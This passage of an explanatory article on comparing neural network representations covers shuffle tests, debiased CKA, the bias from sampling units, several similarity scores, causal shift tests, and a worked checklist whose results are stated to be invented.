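Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which sentences from one passage or frames of a video are not. For example, shuffling the time points of a random walk destroys the wave shape of its scores, so the correlation between the scores of two unrelated walks would look highly significant. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the dependence between inputs, for example by moving whole blocks of them. A single long sequence may have too few blocks for this, so comparing several independent sequences would be safer.

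### Debiased CKA and its limits

For CKA, a formula called debiased CKA can replace most of the shuffling. The diagonal of XXᵀ contains each input's inner product with itself, which is large and positive in any network. In the example of random matrices, each diagonal entry is about d. Multiplying the two networks' diagonals entry by entry and summing the products gives about nd², which is the whole numerator of the chance score. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match, so unrelated networks score about zero and sometimes slightly below.

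Murphy and colleagues show how much debiasing CKA matters for brain data, where there are often more voxels than images. They compared layers of a ResNet-18 with fMRI responses to 720 images. When they shuffled the responses, ordinary CKA stayed almost as high as before, but debiased CKA fell to zero. When the responses were in the correct order, debiased CKA also recovered the familiar match between the order of the layers and the order of the visual areas.

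The debiased score has a different weakness when researchers record only some of a system's units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate that it then multiplies the true CKA by about

1/√[(1 + (D_a − 1)/q_a)(1 + (D_b − 1)/q_b)],

where D_a and D_b are the participation ratios of the full systems and q_a and q_b are the numbers of recorded units. If both systems have a participation ratio of 100 and researchers record 100 units from each, two perfectly aligned systems score about 0.50. Recording 1,000 units from each raises this to 0.91.

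Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for the bias from sampling a limited number of inputs and units, though a small bias remains because CKA is a ratio of estimates. Unit sampling is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can record every unit of an artificial network. Debiasing does not correct for shared input statistics or the choice of the best layer.

### Several scores and a causal test

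Even an unbiased score reflects only one kind of similarity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* tested how well different scores separate families of networks. It compared 35 vision models trained on ImageNet, grouped by architecture and training method. It measured separation with d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by a typical standard deviation.

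RSA separated the families with a d′ of 3.95, linear CKA with 3.91 and soft matching with 3.59. Linear prediction separated them less well. The test rewards sensitivity to differences between families, so RSA's higher score does not make it the more accurate measure of similarity in general. Linear prediction may have scored lower because the families contain much of the same linearly readable information but arrange it differently.

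Reporting held-out linear prediction, Procrustes and one-to-one matching together helps show whether two networks share information, geometry or axes. The paper also combines the scores into a single network of similarities, which separated the families more sharply than any one score. For claims about components, however, the separate scores are more useful.

None of these scores can establish that either network uses the component. An analyst can test this by shifting each network's activations along its component by one standard deviation and checking whether the same outputs change. Shifts of the same size along random directions show how much any disturbance would change those outputs. Swapping hidden states between networks tests a whole subspace in a similar way. But similar effects do not prove that the representations match, and Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks function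 similarly but have misaligned internal representations.

### A checklist for one claim

Suppose someone claims that models A and B, two image networks with different architectures, share their third PC because the two components' scores on 1,000 photographs have a correlation of 0.60. The checks might go as follows, with invented results.

1. Fit the components, the matching and the final score on three separate sets of photographs. The correlation falls to 0.55.
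2. Rerun PCA on split halves. In both models, the third component has a cosine of only 0.7 with its other version, but the plane of the third and fourth components moves by less than 5 degrees. The comparison should therefore use the plane.
3. Match the planes instead of the ranks, allowing for sign. On the final set of photographs, the canonical correlations between them are 0.93 and 0.88.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of layers, on 200 shuffles. The 95th percentile of the larger correlation is 0.15.
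5. Compare untrained copies of both models, and copies of A with different seeds. The larger correlation is 0.40 for the untrained models and 0.95 for the copies of A, so training accounts for much of the match.
6. Rotate the standardised scores within A's plane at random. The rotated axes match B's components as well as the original ones did, so nothing singles out the third component.
7. Shift both models along matched directions in the plane. The same object categories become more likely in both, and random shifts of equal size have little effect.

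These results support the claim that the plane spanned by the third and fourth components in A has a close counterpart in B, and that both models use it.
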